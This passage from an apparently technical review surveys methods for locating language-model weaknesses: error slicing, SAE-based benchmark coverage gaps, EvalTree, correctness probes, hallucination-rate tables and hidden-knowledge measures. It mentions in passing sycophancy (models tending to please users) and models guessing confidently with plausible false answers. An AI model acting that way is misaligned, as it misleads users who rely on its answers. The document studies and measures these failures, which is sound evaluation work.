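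To plant the first failure, the team used a set of face photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. A model trained on these photographs to judge age had trouble with old women and young men. These two groups made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. In a second test, the team removed most images of one subclass from each of 20 broader classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". In 80% of the classes, the caption closest to the hard end of the direction named the rare subclass. Using the direction to choose extra training images also raised accuracy on the rare subclasses more than choosing them by the model's confidence did.

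### The tested model's own activations

Both methods sort errors with CLIP rather than with the tested model's own activations, which gave worse results in both studies. On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues measured what share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered group belonged to the planted group. This share fell by nearly 15 percentage points when they used the trained classifier's final-layer activations. Jain and colleagues suggest that a network may memorise the few old women in its training set and so give them quite different activations from the old women in the test set.

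The gap was much smaller when the planted failure was a misleading correlation. A classifier that relies on sky to detect birds has to represent sky, so its activations can separate the images with sky from the rest. But if a classifier was trained on very few beaver images, it may have no direction for beavers, and then its activations can't group the beaver errors. Internal activations may therefore be better for finding shortcuts than for finding what the model never learned.

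*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that an outside model describes errors in terms of its own concepts, which may have nothing to do with why the tested model failed. The paper instead uses a concept bottleneck model, which must first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then derive a diagnosis from them. For each mistake, the method switches concepts on and off to see which ones change the diagnosis most, then groups the mistakes by the model's predictions for those concepts. This recovered well-known biases better than earlier methods. However, it needs a network built in this way and labels for every concept, so it can't reveal a weakness that involves a concept nobody listed.

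Other successors stay closer to ordinary classifiers. According to *CASPER* (2026), a method called LADDER translates the classifier's own embeddings into a space shared with text. It then searches for sentences that describe how the cases the classifier gets right differ from those it gets wrong. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) adds medical reports and patient data to the images. *GH-ESD* (2025) checks whether errors become more common the better a proposed description fits, instead of dividing cases strictly into members and non-members of a group.

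SAE features may also help sort errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a network to tell CLIP's correct answers from three kinds of error: those on ordinary images, on blurred or otherwise damaged images, and on images altered to fool the model. The network did better with CLIP's SAE features than with its raw embeddings. When CLIP failed, features specific to the right class were less active and features for style or ambiguous content were more active. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise one group of online comments from a few human labels. A small neural network was more accurate with raw activations from Llama 3.1 8B (85.8%) than with SAE features (82.2%), but a linear classifier was more accurate with SAE features (83.0%) than with raw activations (81.0%).

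### Competency Gaps

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, use SAE features to sort all the questions in a benchmark, including those that the model answers correctly. Their method, Competency Gaps, looks for features that the benchmarks barely touch and for features that go with wrong answers. It starts with an activation score for each feature $c$ and question $i$:

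$$s_{c,i} = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} a_{c,i,j}$$

Here $a_{c,i,j}$ is how active the feature is on token $j$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in the question. Dividing by $n_i$ stops long questions from counting more than short ones. The coverage of a feature in one benchmark is its total score divided by the average total of all $K$ features in the dictionary:

$$\text{coverage}_c = \frac{\sum_i s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} \sum_i s_{c',i}}$$

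A value of 1 means that the benchmark exercises the feature as much as the average feature. The performance score is the model's average mark, with each question weighted by how active the feature is on it:

$$\text{performance}_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i \, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

The mark $m_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gets marks of 1, 0 and 1 on three questions, and a feature has activation scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted marks add up to 0.3 and the activation scores to 1.2, so the performance score is 0.25. This is lower than the plain accuracy of 0.67 because the feature is most active on the one question the model got wrong.

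Bohacek and colleagues combine benchmarks by averaging these scores, with equal weight for each benchmark. A feature counts as missing from the benchmarks if its coverage is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and as a model gap if its performance is below that value.

They applied the method to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen3 and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The ten main benchmarks cover factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. Most of the published detail is about Llama, whose dictionary has about 45,000 labelled features.

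### What the benchmarks leave out

A few features dominate the ten benchmarks, including one for discussions of English Premier League football. Another 314 features, fewer than 1% of the dictionary, were missing from all ten. Many of these concern the assistant itself, such as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", and others concern law and regulation.

Some of these absences may arise because the main analysis computes the activation score from the questions, not the model's answers. A feature for the assistant explaining itself would mostly be active in answers, so it could look untested even if the model often explains itself. Bohacek and colleagues also included the replies when they analysed Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies.

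The best-supported findings are those someone can check by reading the benchmark. MMLU, the 57-subject test, had almost no coverage of the features for Cuba and invasions together, or of those for historical events and the Middle East together. A keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. In SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks from twelve software projects, "compilation" and "computer security" had low coverage, and none of the projects is a compiler or a security tool.

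### What a weak feature means

Llama did worst on features for politely refusing requests, keeping professional boundaries, dates, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. It did best on features for programming and for expressing a commitment to help. Bohacek and colleagues link the difference between its results on refusing and on helping to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please the user.

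A low performance score for a feature shows that Llama tended to fail questions on which the feature was active, but those questions may have tested something other than the feature's concept. For example, if the refusal feature is active on a logic puzzle about a rude guest and Llama gets the puzzle wrong, the feature's score falls even though the puzzle didn't require Llama to refuse anything. Testing whether Llama is bad at refusing requires requests that it should refuse.

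Qwen3-4B had a low score on the feature "Foreign languages, names", so the team wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right 80% of the time without names and 30% with them. This is the right kind of test because only the names changed. But all the runs used a single question, and if the names made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time. The team also didn't test names such as John and Michael, so any effect could come from names in general rather than foreign names.

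### The stability tests

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions. The scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. These figures understate the uncertainty because any two runs share most of their questions. For a simple average, drawing new sets of questions of the original size would produce about twice the spread. Also, if a feature is active on only five questions and the model gets all five wrong, the feature scores 0 in every run that keeps at least one of them.

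A score below 0.007 means that the model failed nearly every question on which the feature was active, which is much more likely to happen by chance when there are few such questions. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right. If a feature is active on three of them, the chance that all three are wrong is one in eight, but with 20 questions it is about one in a million. The method reports more than 8,000 gaps for Llama, at least 17% of its features, and more than 10,000 for Gemma, over 60%. Many of these probably depend on very few questions. For three of the other models, the published examples sensibly include only features that are active in at least five benchmarks and have at least 50 supporting questions.

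In another test, the team removed the 100 questions most closely tied to the best-performing features, and the median performance score fell by 0.6%. Removing those tied to the worst-performing features raised it by 1.3%. One would expect any weighted average to change this way after removing mostly right or mostly wrong answers, so these results are weak evidence about whether the features have the right names.

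Paulo and Belrose found that SAE features also vary between training runs, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that rare features in particular can stay inactive when someone rephrases a sentence. Bohacek and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of Llama's answers with Gemma's activations and SAE, and compared the results by theme rather than feature by feature. For example, they matched Llama's feature for explaining how long something takes with Gemma's feature for dates and sequences of numbers. Some such pairs are likely when there are thousands of features to choose from.

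### Matches with known weaknesses

As further support, the team compared their results with two existing tools. The first, garak, attacks a model with prompts meant to expose safety and security problems. In the second, AutoDetect, language models write test questions and grade the answers. Another language model, Gemini, matched each tool's categories with SAE features. Competency Gaps then recovered nearly every weakness that the tools had found. The counts in the paper's appendix also show how many categories it flagged altogether:

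| Tool | Model | Categories compared | Flagged by the tool | Flagged by both | Flagged by Competency Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Llama | 11 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| garak | Gemma | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| AutoDetect | Llama | 116 | 43 | 42 | 115 |
| AutoDetect | Gemma | 116 | 43 | 43 | 116 |

For Llama, Competency Gaps flagged all but one of AutoDetect's 116 categories, and the exception was one that AutoDetect had flagged. Flagging every category would have scored slightly better. Bohacek and colleagues count the 73 extra categories as gaps that AutoDetect missed, but they could just as well be false alarms. The comparison doesn't show which they are, and it is no evidence that the method can separate weak areas from strong ones. It would be fairer to test a ranking of the features by performance, with a minimum number of questions for each.

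### Hard questions

A feature can also get a low score because it is active mostly on hard questions. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, for an average of 60%. A feature for trigonometry is equally active on 100 questions, 80 of them hard. If the model does as well on these as on other questions of the same difficulty, the feature's score is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42%. That is 18 points below the model's average, even though the model has no particular trouble with trigonometry. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work.

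Exam designers have a standard way of separating a student's ability from a question's difficulty, called the Rasch model. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares what language models know about cultures in different languages, uses a version of it:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a probe. The study tests the model on each question in several languages and estimates a separate ability for each language. Since the question is the same, $b$ cancels out in a comparison of two languages.

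A researcher could estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of many other models, then check whether the tested model does worse than expected on questions where a given SAE feature is active. This would find weaknesses specific to the tested model but miss those shared by all the models, because they would be counted as question difficulty. Rewriting the same question with and without the concept, as in the test with Omar and Mahmoud, avoids that problem but takes more work.

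Competency Gaps can't score a concept that has no feature, so correcting for difficulty doesn't help with it. As the previous section explained, concepts without features are often rare, and models are also more likely to be weak on rare concepts.

### Sorting by the text of the question

A researcher can sort questions by skill without looking inside the model being tested. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each question needs, then turns the descriptions into embeddings. It groups questions that need similar skills into clusters and keeps dividing each cluster until it reaches single questions. The language model then writes a summary for every branch of this tree. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right on the branch for counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on the branch for trigonometry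 in geometric figures.

EvalTree reports a branch as weak if a statistical test finds its accuracy clearly below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, 12 right answers out of 40 would count as weak, since a model that is right half the time would do that badly less than 1% of the time. One right answer out of four wouldn't be enough evidence to report a branch. EvalTree also requires the branches directly below to be weak, if they have enough questions, so if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, it reports abstract algebra and not algebra as a whole. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches they test, so a few will look weak by chance.

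The team tested EvalTree by choosing ten weaknesses and simulating the scores of a model that had them. EvalTree recovered the weaknesses better than two other text-based methods did. The team also generated practice problems for the weak branches, and training on these raised Llama's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics problems.

A weak branch can still result from a fault in the evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked well below much smaller models on a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of its prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. The researchers found this by reading the prompts.

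Bohacek and colleagues ran EvalTree on their own five models. For the DeepSeek version of Llama, EvalTree reported weaknesses in polynomial roots, matrix operations and systems of linear equations, while Competency Gaps reported weaknesses in numbers with several digits, boxed final answers and blocks of C# code. A teacher could act on EvalTree's list. The Competency Gaps list might point to a more basic cause, such as arithmetic mistakes, or only to the format of the questions.

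They give two reasons for using activations. Features from the model itself describe what it represents, while an outside embedding may reflect distinctions that the model doesn't make. Individual SAE features are also easier to interpret than the entries of an ordinary embedding. The same features also apply to every benchmark, whereas EvalTree builds a new tree for each one. Features can pick up details that EvalTree tells its language model to leave out, such as a question's specific content, so EvalTree would probably have missed the effect of the names Omar and Mahmoud.

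But a method can keep such details without using the tested model's activations. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups questions by both their text and a description of what went wrong in the answer. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on word embeddings and the probabilities that language models assign to the words, to find the kinds of text on which two models differ. The swap between Llama and Gemma also weakens the first argument. If Gemma's features reveal much the same weak areas in Llama, the result may depend mostly on the questions' text and Llama's marks, and little on Llama's internal representations.

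None of these studies compared the two approaches on a language model with a known weakness. Simulated marks like those in the EvalTree test would put activations at a disadvantage, because the errors would be unconnected to anything inside the model. A fairer test would follow Domino and train a real weakness into a model, for example by fine-tuning it on wrong answers about one kind of chemical reaction. Researchers could then sort the model's errors with its own SAE, with another model's SAE and with EvalTree, and see which method ranks that kind of reaction highest.

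## Predicting from activations when an answer will be wrong

Sorting errors by concept shows which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, but someone reading a single answer needs to know whether that answer is wrong. If a model's activations differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, a program could read the activations while the model runs and warn the user when an answer is likely to be wrong.

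### How often models guess

A language model can also warn the user itself by answering "I don't know", but many models seldom do. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, runs the test on new models and publishes a "hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model.

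$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly right answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. The rates below come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and from the company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

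| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate is nearly three times as high at high effort as at medium, so guessing depends on how people run a model as well as on what it has learned. The rate can also change quickly between model versions. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

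A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right at maximum effort, more than any other model. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

A model can give a wrong answer because it is guessing or because it has learned something false, which it may repeat consistently. An internal sign of uncertainty could expose the guesses but would miss the learned errors. Only the developers can read the activations of the models in the table, so most of the evidence on internal signals comes from smaller, open models.

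### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for features that show whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They labeled a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

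They then ran the models on prompts with these names and recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score for detecting unknown names is

$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names in each group on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. The team wanted features that work for any kind of name, so they rated each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds and picked the one with the highest rating. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the two shares swapped. The best features were in the middle layers.

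In the smaller model, the known-name feature is active on LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-name feature is active on the invented player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". It is also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Because the team used all four kinds of name to choose the features, the results don't show whether the features would also work for other kinds, such as proteins or court cases.

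The features affect what the model does. When the team added the unknown-name direction to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer almost every question in a sample about unknown names. The team compared this with adding ten random features, one at a time. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation vector itself, so the test shows what the direction can do, not how much it normally does. The opposite test gives better evidence of normal use. When the team changed the model's parameters so that no component could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

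The unknown-name direction also affects recall. Some attention components in later layers normally retrieve facts from the last token of a name. Adding the direction made them draw less on that token, even for famous names.

None of this predicts whether a particular answer will be wrong, since a model can know two facts about a player and not the third. To predict individual errors, Ferrando and colleagues searched the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, for features whose activation differs between right and wrong answers. They left out questions the model refused and read the activations just before the answer. The best feature is most active on text about undisclosed information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC on held-out questions was 0.73, meaning that in pairs of one right and one wrong answer, it was more active before the wrong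 one about three-quarters of the time.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Researchers later traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. When someone asks Haiku which sport a person plays, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model toward an apology. Refusing is therefore the default.
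2. The person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, features for known names and known answers suppress both groups.
4. With the refusal out of the way, features related to the person and to sport determine the answer.

The third step happens for Michael Jordan, and Haiku answers "basketball". It doesn't happen for Michael Batkin, a name Haiku has no facts about, and Haiku responds with an apology. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

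The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, Haiku refused to answer.

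This explains one way a model comes to invent an answer, but the evidence is a few prompts to one model. Activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and some other interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. The researchers did not measure how well the features predict wrong answers over a large set of questions. The Karpathy case suggests that they would do badly on obscure facts about famous people, because a warning system that relied on recognised names would rate such questions as safe.

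### Probes trained on right and wrong answers

Researchers can also train a probe to predict errors directly. They ask a model thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activations at the last token of each question. They then train the probe to predict the marks from the activations. On a new question, the probe estimates the chance of an error before the model starts to answer.

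*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used activations to predict whether a model would answer correctly, in three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on quite different sets of knowledge questions. They did better than predictors without access to the activations and better than the models' stated confidence. In models that sometimes answered "I don't know", those answers correlated strongly with the probe's score.

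Similar probes work for programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe used the activation at the last token of a task to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests. It reached an average AUROC of 0.88 on held-out tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so the researchers first removed from every activation the part that a linear formula could predict from length. But length is only one sign of a hard task, and the probe may still have relied on others. The held-out tasks were also random samples from the same collection, so the 0.88 is weak evidence of how well the probe would do on other kinds of programming.

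A probe can also score well just by detecting a question's subject. Suppose a model gets 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions right on a test with equal numbers of both. A probe that rates every chemistry question as risky and every history question as safe has an AUROC of 0.74, yet it doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones within either subject. It adds no information beyond the model's average accuracy in each subject, and it is useless for a third subject. Calculating the AUROC separately for each subject reveals the problem, because the probe then scores 0.5 in both.

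Models that reason at length before answering are harder to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers trained a linear probe for every combination of layer and position after the question, and evaluated only the selected one on the test data. At the high effort setting, it predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76. The paper's explanation is that reasoning changes the representation so that the information is still there but no longer lies along one direction. The nonlinear probe may also have done part of the calculation itself, as in the Othello studies. A probe that reads activations from before the reasoning starts also can't detect a mistake the model makes partway through.

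The same study trained probes to predict how difficult the questions are for people, and linear and nonlinear probes did about equally well. A correctness probe may therefore rely partly on general difficulty. It would still give useful warnings, but to reveal gaps specific to the model, it would have to predict errors better than a baseline that uses only question difficulty. Competency Gaps also lacked this baseline.

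### Signals that need no activations

A probe should also beat cheaper signs of doubt. One of these is the probability that the model gives each possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities measures how evenly they are spread:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is 1 bit when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. A related measure, perplexity, uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. Entropy and perplexity can both be high when the model has learned the fact but could express it in several ways.

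Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, for example ten, then groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris give 0 bits, while five for Paris and five for Lyon give 1 bit. This takes ten runs instead of one, and it misses consistent mistakes, because ten answers that all name the same wrong city also give 0 bits.

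The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes two versions, in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 100 either before it answers or after it has seen its own answer. The replies can be misleading. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various names, it leaned toward "yes" even for names about which it had got every fact wrong. Adding the known-name direction pushed it slightly further toward "yes", so the internal signal has a small influence on what the model reports about itself.

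### Invented names and dates in long answers

An answer that runs to several paragraphs can mix true and false details, so Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, scored every token as the model wrote it rather than giving the question a single score. They had models write detailed texts about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation in the texts and labelled it as supported or not. Anything without enough evidence counted as invented.

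The team trained a linear probe on these labels, using activations from a layer near the end of the network. The probe scores each token, and a name or date gets the highest score among its tokens. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so the probe needs to give high scores to those digits and not to "born". Training began by fitting all the tokens and gradually shifted to fitting the highest-scoring token in each name or date.

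A second version, the LoRA probe, also trained a small number of extra parameters in the layers before the probe. This improves detection but changes the model, so the probe no longer reads only the original activations. Adding a penalty for changes to the output kept the model's behaviour close to the original with little loss of accuracy.

The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Test | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
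|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long answers to health questions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The linear probe beats the low-compute measures by a wide margin on long texts, but its advantage is less clear on short answers. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain entropy did better than the linear probe on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy did slightly better on mathematics. Someone who only needs to check one-line answers may not need a probe.

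Even the best probe makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine details in the long factual texts, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 genuine and 20 invented details, it would flag 8 genuine details and about 14 invented ones. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

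Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to withhold answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. When the system replied "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a threshold, the remaining answers were more accurate. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which the team considers impractical.

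The method looks for invented details, so it can miss false connections between real ones. For example, Haiku's answer about Karpathy falsely connected a real person to a real paper. The labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole phrase when it couldn't trace the error to one name, which catches some of these false connections but makes the labels less precise.

### From one subject to another

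The linear probe did as well on the health questions, which were not in the training data, as on the long factual texts. This is good evidence of transfer, although the training prompts did include some biology. The mathematics result is more surprising, since a wrong solution may contain no invented name or date. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned a broader signal of correctness. Length could also be a factor, because they scored each solution by its highest token score, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. If harder problems lead to longer solutions, length alone would predict some of the errors, so it would be a useful baseline here too.

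Changing the format lowered scores more than switching to health questions did. Probes trained only on short trivia answers, however many, scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. Probes trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short answers. This matters because short answers are much easier to label, and most earlier studies used them.

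The probes also worked on text from other models. When one model read another's text, the AUROC of the reading model's LoRA probe was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on that model's own text. Developers can therefore use an open model to check a closed one's output. However, this result weakens the idea that the probe detects a model's awareness of its own guessing. When Llama reads a text by Mistral, its activations can't include whatever happened inside Mistral as it wrote. The probe must be using something in the text or in what Llama has learned about the subject. This explanation also fits the findings that probes on larger models did better and that text by larger models was harder to check. A small model may lack the facts to recognise that a larger one is right.

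Probes trained on one subject can therefore work on another, at least when the questions in both are factual and similar in format. A researcher would still have to test whether a probe transfers to a specialised domain such as gene regulation. The test requires a few hundred answers from that domain, marked right or wrong and kept out of training, and a comparison of the probe's predictions with those from entropy on the same answers.

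### Distance from familiar activations

A new domain may have no marked answers to train on. A different approach needs only familiar inputs, such as the training data or questions the model is known to handle well. It measures how far the activations on a new input are from those on the familiar ones.

Ordinary distance is misleading because activations vary more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

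$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the new activation vector and $\mu$ is the average activation vector over the familiar inputs. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying by its inverse gives differences less weight in directions where the familiar inputs vary more.

Take a model with two activations. Over the familiar inputs they average 10 and 20, both have a variance of 4, and they tend to rise and fall together:

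$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

One new input gives the activations (12, 22) and another gives (12, 18). Both are 2.83 from the average in ordinary distance. The first input's activations are both 2 above average, as often happens on familiar inputs, and its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{8/7} \approx 1.07$. The second input has one activation 2 above average and the other 2 below, and its Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{56/7} \approx 2.83$. If the familiar activations follow a normal distribution, about 56% of them have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the first input's, but only 2% have one as large as the second's, so a warning system would flag the second.

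A real model may have thousands of activations in each layer. $\Sigma$ can be inverted only if there are more familiar inputs than activations, so researchers often keep just the main directions of variation. Distances also grow with the number of dimensions, and the threshold has to be set on familiar inputs that weren't used to calculate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

The measure detects unfamiliar inputs, which are not the same as wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 20% of 900 familiar questions wrong and 60% of 100 unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions flags exactly those 100, so its AUROC for unfamiliarity is 1. But it misses 180 of the 240 wrong answers and flags 40 questions the model answered correctly, so its AUROC for predicting errors is only 0.60.

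This method also has trouble transferring between domains. If the familiar inputs are all about history, every chemistry question may look distant from them, even those the model answers easily. Adding chemistry questions to the collection removes these false alarms, but it also makes the hard chemistry questions look familiar.

Some errors don't move the activations away from the average, so a distance can't detect them. If the chess network from the first section had never learned to represent checks by knights, it might meet one in an otherwise ordinary position. The pieces, pawn structure and material would all be familiar, and the network wouldn't represent the check, so its activations would lie close to the average. It would suggest a move that leaves the king attacked, and the distance would look normal. Rohweder and colleagues found a model treating the star "rho01 Cnc" as a machine-tool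 term, which may be a real case of the same problem. Computer-controlled machining is a common subject in text, so activations that wrongly represent the star as machining could look familiar.

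## Knowledge that is represented but missing from the answers

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never learned the relevant fact, or because it learned the fact but doesn't express it in its answer. The wrong answer looks the same to a user in both cases, but the remedies differ. Supplying a missing fact takes more training data, a larger model or a source the model can consult. If the model already represents the fact, it may be enough to reword the question, let the model reason before it answers, or train it to use its knowledge better.

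### Facts a model can complete but not recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures without looking at activations. The study uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that name, or answer a question placed after the passage. It "knows" the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model gets eight attempts at each question, which counts as answered if more than half of the gradable replies are right.

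GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When they reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11–12%. Across the models built for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had encoded but could not directly recall, but only 5–20% of those it had not encoded. The encoding test therefore predicts which facts reasoning can recover.

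Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. For strong models, at least on Wikipedia facts, rarity now seems to reduce recall more than it reduces learning.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the two terms are defined. A model has to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but all four to know it. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it would encode 96% of the facts and know only 41%. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, so the effect is smaller. The passage may also help the model guess. Checking the training data would help, but *LUMOS* (2026) notes that studies of what models know rarely do this.

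### Right answers that a model never gives

With access to activations, researchers can also look for facts that a model fails to produce. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the activations at an answer's key tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, to predict whether the answer was correct. They had a model answer each question 30 times and picked the answer that the probe rated highest. On trivia, this raised a Mistral model's accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question, mostly those where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. Some of these kinds include only questions that the model usually gets wrong, so even picking one of the 30 answers at random would have raised accuracy a little.

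Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this finding into a definition. For each question, they collect right and wrong answers and give every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that score, is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one. $K$ resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question, so a probe can't score well just by detecting which questions are easy.

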